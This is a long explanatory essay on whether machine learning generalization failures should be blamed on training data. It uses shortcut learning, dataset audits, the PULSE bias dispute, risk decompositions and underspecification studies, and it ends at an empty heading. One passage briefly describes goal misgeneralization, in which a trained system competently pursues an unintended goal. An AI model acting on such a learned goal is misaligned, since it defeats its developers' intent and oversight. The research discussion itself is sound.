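# Why machine learning practitioners trace generalization failures to the data

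## What does it mean to call a generalization failure a data defect?

Supervised learning is a way of building software from examples. Each example pairs an input with the desired output, such as a photograph with the word "cow", and a training program adjusts the numbers inside a model until its outputs closely match the desired ones. If the outputs are categories, the model is a classifier. Developers of a cow classifier supply labeled photographs rather than a definition of a cow, and training produces some rule that maps photographs to labels.

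A rule that fits one set of examples could still be useless on others, so developers split their examples at random, fit the model to one part (the training set) and measure its accuracy on the other (the test set). Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) explain in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* that the random split gives both parts the same distribution, meaning the same overall pattern of what appears, how often and in what combinations. To expect similar accuracy in use, a developer has to assume that all examples, in training and in use, come independently from one distribution. This is called the i.i.d. assumption, short for "independent and identically distributed". Where it holds, accuracy on the test set is a fair estimate of accuracy in use. A distribution shift is any difference between the distribution of the training data and that of the data the model is used on.

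Sometimes a model does well on the test set and then fails in deployment. The failure is called misgeneralization when the model's behavior fits the training data but goes wrong systematically on new inputs. One common account, the data explanation, is that the training data is at fault, but what this means is less clear than it seems.

### The cow and the pasture

The standard illustration comes from *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018), which tested a commercial image-tagging service on pictures of cows. The service labeled a cow on an alpine pasture "cow" with a confidence of 0.99. For a picture of cows on a beach, its top five labels were "no person", "water", "beach", "outdoors" and "seashore".

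The same researchers also measured the effect with camera traps, which are fixed cameras that fire when an animal passes. A classifier trained on images from ten locations in the American Southwest got 19% of new images wrong at those locations and 41% wrong at locations not in its training data, although the region and the overall mix of species were about the same. Cropping each image to the animal reduced the error rates to 8% and 20%. The error rate still more than doubled at new locations, so the background probably doesn't explain the whole gap. Lighting and camera type also differed between locations.

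The problem has persisted through several generations of models. Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026), in *How Far Is Too Far?*, cut objects out of photographs and pasted them onto backgrounds that suited them less and less. Accuracy fell in all 35 models tested, by roughly 9 to 19 percentage points between the best-matched and the worst-matched backgrounds. With the object erased, six representative models still named it correctly 13.3% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for random guessing among a thousand categories. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) warns that a drop in accuracy on unusual backgrounds does not by itself show reliance on backgrounds, since many errors on an earlier benchmark turned out to be confusions between similar categories. Pasting helps here because it let Bersch's team vary the background while controlling statistically for the object, its size and its position.

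As a simplified running example, suppose a developer trains a cow classifier on photographs from farms. Nearly every cow in them stands on grass, and almost none of the pictures without cows show a pasture. The classifier does very well on the test set but misses cows on a beach, because it responds to the grass. Its rule is a shortcut, meaning that it works on the training and test data but fails when conditions change. Grass is a proxy for cows because the two appear together in training, though they may not appear together later.

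The failure can be described as a fault in the photographs or as a fault in what the classifier learned. In the first description, the problem is that the collection has almost no cows off grass and almost no grass without cows. Anyone could have found this by looking through the photographs before training a model, and the obvious remedy is to add pictures of cows on beaches. In the second description, the problem is that the classifier learned a rule that assigns "cow" to green fields. The developer could check this without changing the collection, by testing the classifier on a picture of an empty pasture. The test is realistic, since Geirhos and his co-authors cite a network that might label a lush, empty hillside "herd of grazing sheep". Both descriptions can be true of the same failure, but they lead the developer to inspect different things.

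### What practitioners count as a data defect

"Bad data" covers several different faults. *Taxonomy of Real Faults in Deep Learning Systems* (2019) draws on interviews with 20 people who build such systems, and "not enough training data" and "wrong labels" were among the five problems that came up most often. The paper's catalog also lists unbalanced data, in which some categories have too few examples, and many faults outside the data, such as a badly chosen loss function (the formula that scores a model's errors during training).

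The RVL-CDIP benchmark contains almost the full range of these defects. It is a collection of 400,000 scanned pages, all from lawsuits against American tobacco companies, in 16 categories such as letter, memo and invoice. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (Larson and Leach, 2026) audits the collection.

| Defect | In the cow collection | In RVL-CDIP, according to Larson and Leach |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels | A cow filed under "horse" | About 10.5% of all pages |
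| Missing cases | No cows on beaches | Image-only models lose 14 to 28 points of accuracy on documents from elsewhere |
| Features that accompany the label by accident | Grass behind nearly every cow | Identification codes stamped on the pages are enough for 69% accuracy |
| Leakage from test to training data | The same photograph in both sets | 35.2% of test pages have a duplicate or near-duplicate in the training set |

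The best reported accuracy on this benchmark is 98.8%. If the wrong labels are spread evenly, a classifier that sorted every page correctly would score only about 89.5%, so the leading models must be reproducing many of the labeling mistakes.

Wrong labels are the easiest defect to understand, but the cow collection has none. Its problem lies in the dataset as a whole, which can mislead a model even when every example is correct. In *CaDO*, Yu and Luo (2026) separate such problems from errors in single examples, and they include gaps in coverage, skewed labels, and cues that happen to occur with one answer. These cues are common in large image collections. *Invisible Shortcuts* (2026) mentions freight cars that appear with graffiti in ImageNet, a standard image benchmark, and cardboard boxes that appear with watermarks in LAION, a huge collection of captioned web images.

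Leakage differs from the other defects on the list because it mainly affects the measurement. Information from the test set reaches the training process, the score comes out too high, and nobody notices that the model is weak. In *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2022) distinguished eight types of leakage and found reports of such errors in 17 scientific fields, affecting 329 papers. When they corrected for leakage in research on predicting civil wars, the apparent advantage of complex models over decades-old statistical methods disappeared. The cow developer can be misled even without leakage, because a clean random split puts pastures behind the cows in both the training and test sets.

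*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (Steinmann, Divo and colleagues, 2024) divides misleading correlations by origin. Some come from careless sampling, as when only the pictures of one category carry a photographer's signature. Others exist in the world. Cows really do spend much of their time on grass, so even a random sample of the world's cows would contain that correlation. Whether it is harmful depends on the task. For a classifier meant to recognize habitats, the grass would be the relevant feature. Calling the grass a defect therefore assumes a view about which rule the classifier should have learned.

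### Three claims in one explanation

The data explanation runs together three claims that can be true or false separately.

- The causal claim: other data would have prevented the failure.
- The remedial claim: changing the data is the best fix.
- The sufficiency claim: nothing beyond the data needs describing.

Suppose the cow developer adds pictures of cows on beaches, in snow and in barns, plus many of empty pastures, and retrains the same kind of model. If the new classifier finds the cows on the beach, the causal claim is true. The remedial claim is also true if the pictures took an afternoon to gather, while redesigning the model would have taken months and might not have worked.

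The sufficiency claim is still false. The original photographs fit at least two rules, one about the animal's shape and one about the color of the ground. Even a complete inventory of the photographs would not show which rule the classifier had learned, so we could not predict how it would label a cow on a beach. Predicting that also requires knowing something about how the model learns or what it learned.

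Geirhos and his co-authors showed this happening in a toy case. They trained a small fully connected network, in which every unit connects to every unit in the next layer, to tell stars from moons. The stars always sat at the top right or bottom left of the picture, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network could solve the task by shape, by the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller), or by location. It learned location, and its accuracy dropped to chance once the shapes moved. A convolutional network could not have taken this shortcut, because it applies the same small filters everywhere in the picture, so changing the learner would remove the failure even if the pictures stayed the same.

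Their general account of shortcuts has two parts. The first is the opportunity for a shortcut, which lies in the data. If most cows in the pictures stand on grass, a model can identify cows by detecting grass. Collecting more pictures of the same sort does not remove the opportunity, and large datasets usually contain many such opportunities. The second part is how the learner combines features into a rule. Training a classifier rewards any feature that separates the categories in the examples, even if it has little to do with what defines them. This is why a classifier labels a cat with the skin texture of an elephant as an elephant.

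Geirhos and colleagues name four things that together make some rules easier to learn than others, and the training data is only one of them. The architecture matters, as with the stars and moons. So does the loss function, because the usual one for classifiers provides little pressure to keep learning once the network has found a simple predictor. The optimization method, which adjusts the network step by step, tends toward simple functions. Such tendencies are usually called inductive bias, meaning that an architecture and training method favor some solutions over others that fit the data equally well. "Data alone rarely constrains a model sufficiently", they write. The Gradient's *Shortcuts*, a popular version by some of the same researchers, explains that location and shape are both valid solutions in the toy case, so there was no reason to expect the network to use shape.

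The learner can contribute more to a failure than this suggests. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) analyzes a case in which the network learns a shortcut even though the data favor the intended rule. Each input is a string of numbers $x_1, \dots, x_d$, each either $+1$ or $-1$. The correct label is $y = -x_1 x_2$, which is $+1$ when the first two numbers differ and $-1$ when they match. This rule fits every example. The shortcut is to predict the label from the third number, $x_3$, which equals the label in a fraction $1-\lambda$ of the examples and contradicts it in the rest.

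They proved that a two-layer network under standard training nevertheless learns the shortcut. As $d$ grows, its accuracy approaches 100% on examples where $x_3$ agrees with the label and 0% on those where it does not. This happens even with enough examples for the network to learn the intended rule if $x_3$ carried no information. The shortcut depends on only one number, and the network's weight on it grows exponentially fast early in training. The network then classifies most examples correctly by a comfortable margin, so they produce little further correction and the intended rule stays suppressed. The proof requires exceptions to be very rare ($\lambda$ must shrink as $d$ grows). Preliminary evidence suggests that at a fixed rate of exceptions, the network eventually learns the intended rule without forgetting the shortcut. So the causal claim may well hold here, since more exceptions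 in the data would probably help, but no one could have predicted the failure from the data alone.

Evidence from large models and real documents points the same way, though less clearly. Bersch and colleagues examined one image model and found failures in which many patches of the image indicated the right object but the final prediction missed it. Re-ranking the model's answers using that evidence raised accuracy by up to 5.7 points on the images they analyzed, without any new training images. Most of the decline, however, came from images where the model had found little evidence of the object. Larson and Leach report that models that read the text of the pages lost only 3 to 4 points on documents from outside the tobacco archive, while image-only models lost 14 to 28. How a dataset's gaps hurt a model therefore depends partly on what the model takes in from the dataset.

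Defenders of the data explanation can reasonably reply that practitioners mostly use a few standard architectures and training methods. With those held fixed, differences in outcome will largely follow differences in data, so in practice a description of the data is enough, much as an investigator can blame a fire on a match without mentioning oxygen. This seems right as a rule for where to look first, but it supports the claim that data is sufficient to explain a failure only if the learner is treated as a constant. Even then, the data doesn't fully determine the outcome. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) point out in *Goal Misgeneralization* that when two functions both do well on the training data, chance can help decide which one training returns, for example through the random numbers a model starts from.

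### The rival account and four reasons to pass it over

The goal explanation locates the fault in an aim the system has learned. "Rule" is a better word than "aim" for what the cow classifier learned, but "aim" sounds more natural for an agent, a system that takes a sequence of actions, each of which can affect what it encounters next. In goal misgeneralization, a system still acts competently in a new situation but pursues an unintended goal, whereas in a capability failure it no longer acts competently.

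Someone can accept the goal explanation and still think the data mattered. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) attributes goal misgeneralization to training on a limited amount of data, and in one case that Shah and colleagues studied, more varied training eliminated it. The two accounts conflict over the sufficiency claim and sometimes over the remedial claim.

Practitioners could still favor the data explanation for four reasons. Under the i.i.d. assumption, training data and deployment data come from one source, so when a tested model fails, practitioners naturally suspect the dataset. Classifiers do not appear to have goals, so the goal explanation has nothing obvious to refer to. Practitioners also have ready access to data fixes, which change only which examples a model trains on or how much each one counts. Finally, publication incentives may reward work on datasets,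 which would make the data explanation popular whether or not it is true.

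## Do practitioners in fact look to the dataset first?

Practitioners largely do look to the dataset first, at least for fairness problems, where a system works worse for some groups of people than for others. Most of the direct evidence concerns these problems. Holstein, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Fairness in Machine Learning Systems*, interviewed 35 people from 25 product teams at 10 large companies and then surveyed 267 practitioners. Most interviewees said their teams saw data collection, rather than model development, as the most important place to intervene. Of the 21% of survey respondents who said their teams had tried to fix a fairness problem, 73% had collected more training data, the most common strategy. Academic fairness researchers at the time mostly took the dataset as given and proposed algorithms to correct for it.

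The 73% is weaker evidence than it looks because it represents only about 41 of roughly 56 people (21% of 267). Holstein's team recruited by snowball sampling, asking contacts to pass the invitation on to their own contacts, and for the interviews they sought out teams whose products had drawn press coverage for bias. They acknowledge that this may have given them unusually motivated participants. The study also predates the current generation of language models.

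A further limit is that the dataset is an unusually obvious place to look for the cause of a fairness problem. If a speech recognizer fails for people with one accent, anyone can count the recordings with that accent. Many other failures involve nothing so easy to count, so the habit of looking to the dataset first could be weaker outside fairness work.

### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

More recent interviews show the same pattern in fairness work. For *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle*, Boufaied, Nguyen and De Souza Santos (2025) interviewed 26 practitioners with projects across 23 countries. Twelve described data-related fairness challenges and three described model-related ones. All the concerns they raised about the early stages of a project were about data, mainly imbalanced categories and bad labels. That result is weaker evidence, because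 early in a project there is no model to blame. But data problems also dominated when the interviewees discussed checking a finished system, where only four of the 26 mentioned difficulties with the model. One of the four complained that a neural network "uses everything in the image", a problem similar to that of the cow and the pasture.

*Fairness-in-the-Workflow* (2025) reports that 11 people who build recommender systems at seven big technology companies start by forming hypotheses about unfairness in the training data, yet all of them spend more than half their working hours on models. Earlier interviews on the low status of data work also found this preference for working on models.

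Outside fairness, the evidence is thinner but suggests a similar pattern. Naveed, Grundy and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Practitioners' Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*, surveyed 91 practitioners about problems in deployed systems. The largest group of problems, at 38%, concerned the accuracy and correctness of outputs. Respondents attributed these to differences between training and production data, changes in user behavior or context, poor data quality, and cases the model had never seen, all of which concern the inputs. The usual remedy was to retrain the model. For fairness violations, respondents blamed biased algorithms as well as imbalanced data.

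"The data" can also mean the software that prepares it. *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems* (2025) describes how teams trace a fault back through recent code changes, configuration updates and the scripts that transform the data. One practitioner found that a filter had been silently dropping a quarter of the team's data. Teams sometimes also checked training scripts for faults that training had introduced. This ordinary debugging leads to the dataset partly because data pipelines change often and leave records of their changes.

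### The PULSE dispute

These studies show what practitioners do but offer little argument for doing it. The best-known public argument for it came out of a dispute in June 2020 over PULSE, a program that turns a blurred photograph of a face into a sharp one. PULSE uses a generator, a network trained to produce realistic faces, to search for a face that matches the blurred photograph when shrunk to the same size. Many different faces can match. When someone gave PULSE a pixelated picture of Barack Obama, it returned the face of a white man.

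Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner then at Facebook, offered an explanation on Twitter: "ML systems are biased when data is biased." He wrote that the generator had learned from a collection of mostly white faces, and that exactly the same system trained on a dataset from Senegal would make everyone look African. His comparison holds the system fixed and changes only the data, so it attributes the bias to the data alone.

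LeCun gave a fuller argument in the exchange that followed, which The Gradient collected. Engineers used to design a model's features by hand, such as particular measurements of a face, and those choices were a major source of bias. Practitioners now feed raw inputs to generic architectures that learn their own features. LeCun argued that choosing between a simple statistical classifier and a convolutional network working from pixels does not bias a system toward certain types of people, which leaves data as the primary source of bias. The same reasoning extends to standard objectives, since a formula summing errors over pixels contains no term for anyone's race. LeCun explicitly set aside inductive bias in the technical sense, and recommended equalizing how often each category appears during training.

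This argument repeats the earlier defense of the data explanation, which was based on the use of standard methods, and adds the premise that those methods are neutral between social groups. It is a good argument about where bias enters but a weaker one about what happens to the bias afterwards, and it was challenged on that point in several of the replies.

Timnit Gebru, a leading researcher on fairness, objected that one cannot reduce the harms of these systems to dataset bias. Charles Isbell pointed out that learning algorithms have inductive biases of their own, and that blaming the data excuses designers from examining their own assumptions. Isbell also warned that if engineers rely on learned features instead of building in what they know about a problem, they can convey that knowledge only by finding perfect data. Maxim Raginsky thought LeCun's position was inconsistent. Researchers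 generally accept that what a network learns depends on more than its data, and Raginsky saw no reason to drop that view when discussing bias. Yoav Goldberg added that systems can amplify a small bias in their data.

LeCun replied that his original remark was about this one system and that he had never said "only". He then listed five causes of social bias in machine learning: the data, the features, the architecture, the objective function and the way people deploy the system. So within about a day, the most prominent defender of the data explanation had rejected the claim that data alone explains bias, while maintaining that data was the main cause and the best place to act.

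### One generator, two methods

Keeping the data fixed and changing the method can test Goldberg's point about amplification. Jalal, Karmalkar and colleagues (2021) did this in *Fairness for Image Generation with Uncertain Sensitive Attributes*, using cats and dogs because they are easier to tell apart than human groups with disputed boundaries.

They begin with a calculation. Suppose 80% of the animals are dogs, and the photographs are so blurred that even the most cat-like blur $y$ is only twice as likely to come from a cat as from a dog. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the animal is a dog is

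$$\Pr(\text{dog} \mid y) = \frac{0.8\,p(y \mid \text{dog})}{0.8\,p(y \mid \text{dog}) + 0.2\,p(y \mid \text{cat})} \geq \frac{0.8}{0.8 + 0.2 \times 2} = \frac{2}{3}.$$

Dog is therefore the better guess for every photograph, so a method that maximizes accuracy will draw a dog every time, even though 20% of the data are cats. The method picks the likelier answer and has no rule specific to dogs or cats. It would draw a cat only if a cat photograph were more than four times as likely as a dog photograph to produce the blur.

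Posterior sampling instead draws an answer at random according to its probability. Given the most cat-like blur, it would produce a cat one time in three. Over many photographs, it should turn as many cats into dogs as dogs into cats, because the true animal and the reconstructed one are both random draws from the same distribution.

Jalal's team trained three generators on different mixtures of cat and dog photographs, shrank test photographs to 8 by 8 pixels, and had both methods reconstruct them using the same generator. The unbalanced test sets had the same proportions as the training data.

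| Generator's training data | Method | Cats turned into dogs | Dogs turned into cats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% cats, 80% dogs | PULSE | 101 of 125 | 10 of 500 |
| 20% cats, 80% dogs | Posterior sampling | 70 of 125 | 59 of 500 |
| 50% cats, 50% dogs | PULSE | 160 of 500 | 179 of 500 |
| 50% cats, 50% dogs | Posterior sampling | 119 of 500 | 146 of 500 |
| 80% cats, 20% dogs | PULSE | 1 of 500 | 123 of 125 |
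| 80% cats, 20% dogs | Posterior sampling | 71 of 500 | 94 of 125 |

Experiments with cats and dogs support LeCun's prediction about Senegal. When most of the training images are of cats, PULSE turns nearly all the dogs into cats, and when the mixture is even, it makes roughly as many errors in each direction. Changing the data can therefore reverse the bias or, with an even mixture, largely remove it.

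The results count against the sufficiency claim. With a generator trained on 20% cats and 80% dogs, PULSE got about 80% of cats and 2% of dogs wrong, while posterior sampling made nearly equal numbers of errors on each. Both methods used the same generator and training data, so the data alone cannot explain the difference. The training mixture also matched the test population, so there was no distribution shift, though one could still call the 80/20 imbalance a defect.

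Posterior sampling only partly solves the problem. Equal numbers of errors in groups of different sizes mean different error rates, and it still got 56% of the cats wrong, compared with 12% of the dogs. Jalal and colleagues acknowledge that a minority will always have the higher error rate under this method. Posterior sampling also made more errors in total than PULSE with both unbalanced generators (129 against 111, and 165 against 124), as one would expect if favoring the majority improves accuracy. Its reconstructions of human faces, including Obama's, look better than PULSE's, but the two methods used different generators for the faces, so the animals provide the cleaner comparison.

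The paper also shows that whether a method treats groups equally depends on how people are divided into groups. Suppose a method reconstructs white, South Asian and East Asian people as members of their own group equally often, say 70% of the time. If some of the remaining South Asians come out as East Asian, or the reverse, then more than 70% of Asians come out as Asian, and the method is unequal between Asian and white people. Unless the photographs are clear enough to separate the subgroups perfectly, no method can equalize the rates under both ways of dividing people.

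### Generic methods with unequal effects

PULSE is an unusual system, and it is not supervised learning in the strict sense because its generator learns from unlabeled images. *Moving beyond “algorithmic bias is a data problem”* (Hooker, 2021) argues that a model's design also contributes to bias in machine learning more broadly. Hooker, then a researcher at Google Brain, calls the belief that a model merely reflects the bias in its dataset "surprisingly sticky" and gives examples of routine design choices that affect groups unequally.

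How developers train and compress a model can affect its accuracy on some groups and features more than others. Differential privacy limits how much a model can reveal about any one person in its training data. Developers commonly implement it by capping each example's influence on training and adding random noise, which reduces accuracy most on darker-skinned faces and on tweets in African-American English. Developers also shrink models to run on cheaper hardware by pruning (deleting connections) or quantization (storing numbers less precisely). Hooker's research found that this harms performance disproportionately on rare groups but preserves it on common features. Networks tend to learn rare and difficult features late, so stopping training early loses more of these than of the common ones.

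These examples directly answer LeCun's argument from generic methods. Pruning is a generic method that nobody designs with a social group in mind, yet it affects groups unequally because it saves capacity at the expense of rare cases, and some groups are rare in the data. LeCun's argument shows that a method doesn't single out any group, but not that it affects all groups equally.

In each of Hooker's examples, the data contains an imbalance and the design choice makes its effects worse, so the data is still part of the cause. Hooker accepts this and says the aim is not to persuade anyone to ignore the data. The disagreement with LeCun is mostly about remedies. To resample or reweight the data, developers must know in advance which features cause the problem, and have labels for those features and all their possible proxies. Hooker thinks this is usually infeasible for large collections of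 images or text, whereas a developer can change a compression setting without labeling anything. Hooker also worries that calling bias a dataset problem lets model designers treat it as someone else's job.

### Which of the three claims practitioners hold

Practitioners widely believe, with some confidence, that different data would have prevented the failure. This claim appears throughout the interviews and surveys, LeCun defended it in public, and neither Hooker nor Jalal's results contradict it. The critics say that other changes would also have prevented the failure, which is compatible with the claim.

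For practitioners, fixing the data first is more of a default than a conviction. In the interviews by Holstein and colleagues, a product manager for an image-captioning system called data collection the team's usual starting point, while a developer of another captioning system called it a "last resort" because of the cost. About a third of survey respondents did not report any control over data collection, and 63% said that tools to help them choose between fixing the data and fixing the model would be very or extremely useful, which suggests that many were not sure the data was the best fix.

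One team in the study had a captioning system that often labeled female doctors as nurses. A developer reported that the team had traced the problem to imbalances in the training data, but the solution another member described was to change the output, replacing both labels with "healthcare professional".

Hardly anyone defends the sufficiency claim when pressed, but teams can act on it without believing it. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026), a review of published work and industry sources, finds that monitoring tools detect problems much better than they diagnose them. Automated retraining is usually a preset response rather than one chosen to fit an established cause. If the retrained model performs well, the team doesn't need to find out what the old one had learned. Practitioners also seem to give that information low priority. When Naveed and colleagues asked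 practitioners which improvements they wanted in monitoring tools, explanations of problems and their root causes received 7% of the selections, the smallest share of the eight options.

None of these studies asked practitioners whether they consider what goal a model has learned, so the absence of such answers is only weak evidence that they never do. There are hints that practitioners use different vocabulary for different systems. One respondent to the monitoring survey, explaining why a language model's answers were unreliable, blamed the model for not following the instructions in its prompt and did not mention training data.

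## How does the i.i.d. assumption make the dataset the suspect?

The theory that justifies trusting a test score assumes that the data are i.i.d. If a classifier passes its test and then fails in use, there are only a few possible causes under that theory, and the most likely one usually goes by a name that refers to the data.

### What a test score guarantees

Let $P$ be the distribution of the developer's labeled photographs. Let the loss $\ell(f(x), y)$ be 1 if the classifier $f$ gives photograph $x$ a label other than the correct label $y$, and 0 otherwise. The risk of $f$ is its average loss over everything $P$ can produce:

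$$R_P(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\,[\ell(f(x), y)].$$

With this loss, the risk is simply the error rate. Nobody can compute it exactly, because nobody has every photograph that $P$ could produce. The developer can only compute the empirical risk, which is the average loss on a particular set $S$ of $n$ examples:

$$\hat R_S(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(f(x_i), y_i).$$

Training searches for a classifier with low empirical risk on the training set, usually with a smoother loss that is easier to minimize. The test error is the empirical risk on the test set.

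A generalization bound limits how far the empirical risk is likely to be from the true risk. Suppose the developer settles on $f$ before looking at the test set, and the $n$ test examples are independent draws from $P$. Then a standard result, Hoeffding's inequality, guarantees that with probability at least $1-\delta$

$$|\hat R_S(f) - R_P(f)| \le \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

For 10,000 test examples and 95% confidence, the right-hand side is about 1.4 percentage points. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, get about one point from a more exact calculation. The bound for the training set is much looser because training picked $f$ to fit those examples, so the bound has to hold for every classifier that training might have picked. With $M$ candidates, $\ln(2/\delta)$ becomes $\ln(2M/\delta)$. For a large neural network, $M$ is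 so big that simple bounds of this kind are almost uninformative, which is one reason developers rely on a separate test set.

The bound holds for any distribution $P$, so the developer needs no theory of cows or pastures, but it applies only to data drawn from that same $P$. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes a test score as a contract about average performance on future data from the training distribution. The contract doesn't cover photographs from some other distribution $Q$, and it can stop applying when a system's own actions change the data it later receives. It also doesn't specify how $f$ arrives at its answers, so the theory gives no reason to prefer one of two classifiers with the same risk.

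### Why the blame falls on the data

The error rate in deployment splits into three terms:

$$R_Q(f) = \underbrace{\hat R_{\text{train}}(f)}_{\text{training error}} + \underbrace{R_P(f) - \hat R_{\text{train}}(f)}_{\text{generalization gap}} + \underbrace{R_Q(f) - R_P(f)}_{\text{shift term}}.$$

This decomposition is just arithmetic, since the intermediate quantities cancel, but it works well as a diagnostic. The developer can measure the training error and subtract it from the test error to estimate the generalization gap. Any remaining deployment error is the shift term.

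Ng (2022) teaches this procedure in *Machine Learning Yearning*, a guide for practitioners, using the example of a cat detector trained mostly on internet pictures but meant for pictures from a phone app. The detector gets 1% of its training pictures wrong, 1.5% of new pictures from the training distribution, and 10% of the phone pictures, so the three terms are 1, 0.5 and 8.5 percentage points. Ng calls a large training error "bias" and a large generalization gap "variance". He calls the 8.5 points "data mismatch" because the training data is a poor match for the data the developer cares about.

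Ng's advice follows from the name "data mismatch". He recommends finding out how the two sets of data differ, then looking for training data that better matches the examples the system gets wrong. If a speech recognizer fails on recordings made in cars, the developer should get more of those recordings or mix road noise into the quiet ones. Ng warns that this isn't guaranteed to work, and he mentions methods for adapting an algorithm to a new distribution only in a footnote, as less widely used. The online lesson *Bias and variance with mismatched data distributions* teaches the same analysis. Its instructor first describes the problem as one of learning, saying the algorithm "has learned to do well on a different distribution", and then calls it data mismatch. The instructor also admits that there are no very systematic ways to fix it.

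It is easy to see why a practitioner reasons this way. By the time the shift term comes up, the classifier has fit its training data and passed a fair test on new examples, so the model appears to be in order. The inference is also half right. If $P$ and $Q$ are the same distribution, the shift term is zero for every classifier, so a shift term above zero proves that the distributions differ. But it doesn't follow that the difference between the distributions determines how large the term is. If $p$ and $q$ give the probability of each labeled photograph under $P$ and $Q$, then

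$$R_Q(f) - R_P(f) = \sum_{x,y} \bigl(q(x,y) - p(x,y)\bigr)\,\ell(f(x), y).$$

The first factor describes the two collections of photographs, and the second describes which photographs the classifier gets wrong. A shift does damage only where it makes the classifier's errors more common.

### Two classifiers and one shift

Suppose half of the cow developer's photographs show a cow. In 95% of all the photographs, the background matches the label, with grass behind a cow and something else when there is no cow. Classifier A uses only shape and misclassifies 5% of the photographs because the view is poor. Classifier B uses only the background, so it is also wrong 5% of the time. In deployment, grass appears in half of the photographs with cows and half of those without, and nothing else changes.

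| | Classifier A (shape) | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Training error | 5% | 5% |
| Generalization gap | 0 | 0 |
| Shift term | 0 | 45 points |
| Error in deployment | 5% | 50% |

B now does no better than chance, while A does as well as before. Both classifiers had the same training data and were tested under the same shift, so B's 45-point drop depends on what B learned as well as on the photographs.

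The data limits how large the shift term can be. Since the loss is never more than 1, the shift term cannot exceed the total variation distance between $P$ and $Q$, which is half the sum of $|q(x,y) - p(x,y)|$ over all labeled photographs. In this example the distance is 0.45. B's shift term reaches that limit, while A's is zero. Someone who knew both distributions perfectly could calculate the limit, but couldn't tell from them alone how large a given classifier's shift term would be.

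For some shifts there is no equivalent of classifier A. Ng gives the example of predicting house prices in New York and Detroit from floor area. Houses of the same size sell for very different prices in the two cities, so no single function of area can be right in both, and "data mismatch" is a good description of the problem. Ng contrasts this with the cat pictures, where one function gives the right label wherever the picture came from. The cow on the beach is like the cat pictures, because a rule that works on both farms and beaches exists, but the classifier didn't learn it.

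Real models can also differ greatly in how much accuracy they lose under the same shift. Recht's team built new test sets for two standard image benchmarks, repeating the original collection procedures as closely as they could. On CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten categories, the best model lost 2.9 points of accuracy and an older method lost 12.5. This gap resembles the one between A and B, but it is weaker evidence because the models were not equally accurate to begin with (98.4% and 85.6%). Across models, the relationship between accuracy on the old and new test sets was nearly linear. Two networks of different designs that had scored 93.5% and 93.0% lost 8.3 and 8.1 points. For this mild shift, which Recht and colleagues attribute to slightly harder images, a model's original test score was nearly enough to predict its drop in accuracy, without any knowledge of the rule it had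 learned. The case against the data explanation therefore needs models that have equal test scores but perform differently under a shift.

### Underspecification

In the cow example, even combining shape and background can't raise accuracy above 95% on the training distribution if the two cues' errors are independent. The combined rule gives the same answer as A and B when they agree, and when they disagree, each is equally likely to be right. Accuracy alone therefore gives no basis for choosing A over B in training.

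D'Amour's team call this condition underspecification. A pipeline, the whole procedure for training and validating a model, is underspecified if it can return many models that have equally good test scores but behave differently elsewhere. They contrast this with a structural conflict between the training data and the intended use, as when a skin-cancer classifier relied on the ink marks surgeons had drawn around suspicious lesions. The marks record a doctor's judgment, which may rest on information that is not in the picture, so the most accurate classifier for those pictures has to use them. A small change would turn the cow example into a structural conflict. If the background matched the label 97% of the time, B would beat A, and no combination of the two cues would beat B. Even perfect training would then return the wrong rule, and the case for blaming the data would be strongest.

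Retraining helps tell the two conditions apart. In a structural conflict, models trained the same way should share the same defect. If the pipeline is underspecified, the models should have similar test scores but behave differently on other data. D'Amour and colleagues therefore retrained models many times on the same data, changing little except the random seed. The seed is a number that determines the random choices made during training, such as the initial weights and the order of the examples.

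For one case study they trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on ImageNet, and fine-tuned 30 copies of BiT, a larger model already trained on 300 million other images. The BiT copies differed in their seeds and in the method of setting their initial weights. The team then tested all the copies on corrupted ImageNet pictures and on ObjectNet, which shows everyday objects in unusual positions and settings. The table gives average accuracy, with the standard deviation between copies in parentheses.

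| Test images | ResNet-50 (50 copies) | BiT (30 copies) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The ResNet copies' scores varied more than 20 times as much on pixelated pictures as on ordinary ones, and a copy's score on ordinary pictures was a poor predictor of its score on pixelated ones. Pretraining on far more images reduced the variation for pixelation but not for contrast. Still, all the copies did badly on pixelated pictures. They lost around 56 points on average, and the standard deviation between them was only 2.4, so most of this shift term is common to the whole pipeline. The copies shared an architecture and a training method as well as a dataset, so this doesn't show that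 the data caused the drop. D'Amour's team also note that changing the seed explores only a few of the models a pipeline could return, so their method probably understates the problem.

Another of their case studies shows larger differences. They trained five copies of the language model BERT on the same text and fine-tuned each copy 20 times to rate how similar two sentences are. All 100 models did about equally well, with ratings that correlated with human ratings at 0.87 to 0.90. The team then used each model to test whether "a doctor is walking" was closer to "a woman is walking" or to "a man is walking", and did the same for other occupations. The correlation between a model's results and the actual share of women in each occupation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, and a model's score on the main task was a poor predictor of this correlation. So the same training data could produce a model that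 relied strongly on gender stereotypes or one that relied on them much less, and a developer who trained one model and checked only its accuracy wouldn't know how strongly it relied on them.

### How large is the effect?

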